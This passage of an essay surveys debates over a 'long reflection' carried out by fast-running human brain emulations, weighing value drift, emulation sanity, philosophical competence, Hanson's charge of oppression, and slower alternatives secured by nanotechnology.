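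The deliberators would have more authority if they could only make recommendations. Ireland used a similar arrangement in 2017, when a citizens' assembly of 99 members recommended reforming the abortion law, and voters decided the matter in a referendum the following year. But voters need time to follow the argument. At a thousand times human speed, the deliberators would produce a century of debate every five weeks, and the public would have to either trust them or wait for someone to explain it. At five times human speed, a hundred deliberators would write about as much as 500 living scholars, which other people could at least read and criticise. So if the public has to give real consent, most of the benefit of extreme speed disappears.

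A hundred people in a computer also might not discover what a whole society would. Many past moral improvements happened because victims of injustice protested, went on strike and persuaded others. A small group that never met those victims might not see the problem. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some possible victims, such as chickens and digital minds designed never to complain, can't campaign for themselves in any society. Deliberate reflection may be the only way to notice such wrongs.

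### Drift, madness and changes of mind

One of Christiano's readers imagined kidnapping him and keeping him in a box for the rest of his life to work on a single moral question. The reader suggested that after ten years Christiano might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the imagined volunteer could start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community. The reader thought early decisions about those surroundings might affect the final answer, and that someone with unlimited computing power might enjoy himself and never answer. Another reader thought it far too hard for one person to build a society that stayed productive and kept its values.

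A hundred real deliberators would have each other for company, but running too fast would cut them off from everyone else. If a living person takes ten seconds to answer a question, an emulation running at five times human speed waits 50 seconds, and one running at a thousand times human speed waits nearly three hours. Wyeth accepts that running an emulation ten thousand times faster than everything around it could drive it insane, though he thinks a competent project would avoid this.

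He also expects a sane emulation to drift away from the values of the person it was copied from unless it keeps studying her. The scanning methods described earlier would make this impossible, because they involve cutting up her brain. The project could compare the emulation with recordings of her or with the memories of people who had known her, but neither would show what she would have thought after 50 more years.

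A project could prevent drift by restarting its deliberators from their saved files, but then they could not learn anything. The deliberators are supposed to change their minds, and a test that counted every change of values as a fault would have rejected a slave owner who came to oppose slavery. One of Wyeth's readers thought a future self hundreds of years older might horrify him. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The reader thought this was mostly circular, because people judge the change by the values they have now.

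The best available check is probably to run several groups separately. If copies of the same people, starting with different books and companions, all reached the same conclusion, that conclusion would be less likely to be an accident. A project could also vary the uncertain parts of the brain model. If a deliberator became a pacifist under one plausible setting and a militarist under another, neither view should be given much weight. But every group would share any mistake in the scan, and each extra group would cost another $350 billion. At five times human speed, it would also take ten calendar years to see how a deliberator turned out after 50 subjective years, and 2,000 calendar years to see how one turned out after 10,000.

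### Wei Dai's doubts about human philosophers

Even a perfectly accurate, sane emulation might not be good enough at philosophy, a problem that Wei Dai has written a lot about and raised in the discussion under Wyeth's post. There may be correct ways to turn confused human feelings into consistent values, but an emulated person might be unable to find them even with more time, or might not care to look.

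Dai fears that people could then control whole galaxies and do terrible things with them, or waste most of their potential. A project might avoid this by choosing unusually good philosophers, but they would not be representative. For example, Dai says skilled philosophers are much more likely to be atheists, so many religious people would oppose letting them decide. The deliberators might also use their power for themselves.

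Dai would prefer to pause AI until people understand what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, and then build an AI assistant that is very good at such reasoning. He would build it only after a pause of several decades, and probably after making people more intelligent. Uploading a few carefully chosen people seems "somewhat ok" to him but a lot scarier.

Wyeth's main aim is to prevent extinction. He argues that if some emulations could work out their values, they would prosper, and if they could only build an AI to do it for them, they would have plenty of time once the immediate danger was over. He also doubts that governments could maintain a very long pause, because computing keeps getting cheaper. His answer is a reasonable defence of using emulations in an emergency, but it gives little reason to let them settle humanity's long-term future. Dai's proposal has a similar difficulty,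 because people would need good philosophical judgement to recognise when they had understood philosophy well enough.

### Would any long reflection be oppressive?

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), Hanson argues that nobody should attempt a long reflection. Over a few decades, many small choices add up to changes that society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. To prevent such changes for centuries, somebody would have to control far more of everyday life than is necessary to prevent nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this would require a true world government. People would also get used to a static world and might come to see it as ideal. The reflection might never end if any small group could veto ending it.

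In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker adds that the plan may be circular. Eliminating existential risk might first require momentous political choices, such as creating a global government, and these are the kind of choices people were supposed to reflect on. He also asks why anyone who could spend 10,000 years on philosophy together would want to stop.

In *The Precipice*, Ord had tried to avoid a world state by suggesting that the world needs only the minimum of binding international rules that would stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. He thinks a single world government might even increase the risk, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values. This answers Hanson on preventing catastrophes, but people who are free to do everything else will still change the world in ways that are very hard to reverse.

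In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one person suggested banning only what nobody could reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that if the cost of reversal doesn't matter, perhaps nothing except extinction is irreversible. That rule would prohibit very little, and under a stricter one, officials would have to decide how much cost is too much. Another participant observed that human societies changed very slowly for most of history, so a static world might suit people better than Hanson thinks. A third gave the example of a treatment that stops ageing, and doubted that any government could forbid it for thousands of years while philosophers considered the consequences.

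Several participants accepted that a long reflection might be rather dystopian, but thought extinction or uncontrolled competition between emulations would be worse. Hanson agreed that extinction would be worse, but he preferred his competitive world of emulations to a reflection that never ended. He also wasn't confident that the rules people would choose after reflecting would improve that world.

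Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, objects instead to using a future reflection as a reason to put off moral questions today. He argues that if careful, compassionate people control the future, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where things go wrong by accident and such people never get control. The promise of a long reflection does nothing to prevent those cases.

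Emulations weaken Hanson's objection in one respect, because a government that has to prevent irreversible changes for four months or ten years needs much less control over people's lives than one that has to do so for centuries. At five times human speed, however, even a 300-year reflection would restrict everyone else for 60 years. The deliberators could also get used to their static world, since they would experience the full 300 years. Governments could set a calendar deadline in advance for the deliberators to report, followed by a public vote. But nobody knows how long the work should take, so a deadline might force them to stop too early.

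### Time without faster thinking

Nanotechnology might give people time to reflect, through an active shield or a ban on AGI enforced by nanomachines, but they would have to reflect at ordinary human speed. If the protection had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have a 74 per cent chance of lasting through a 300-year reflection. Emulations running at five times human speed would finish the same reflection in 60 years, and the protection would have a 94 per cent chance of lasting that long.

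If ordinary people carried out the reflection instead of emulations, everyone could take part. Eight billion people each spending one hour a week on it would do more than 200 million years of full-time work every year, compared with about 500 years of work for the hundred emulations. Nanofactories might also make food and goods so cheap that people had much more free time, though they couldn't be forced to spend it on ethics. People also wouldn't need to accept the judgement of copied strangers or worry about errors in a brain model.

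The values of an ordinary society also drift. Three centuries is about ten generations, so the people who finished the reflection would not be the ones who agreed to begin it. But they would live in the society they were discussing and could see how its new ideas worked in practice, which emulations in a sealed computer could not do. They could also take their time developing emulations, then decide how much of the reflection to entrust to them.
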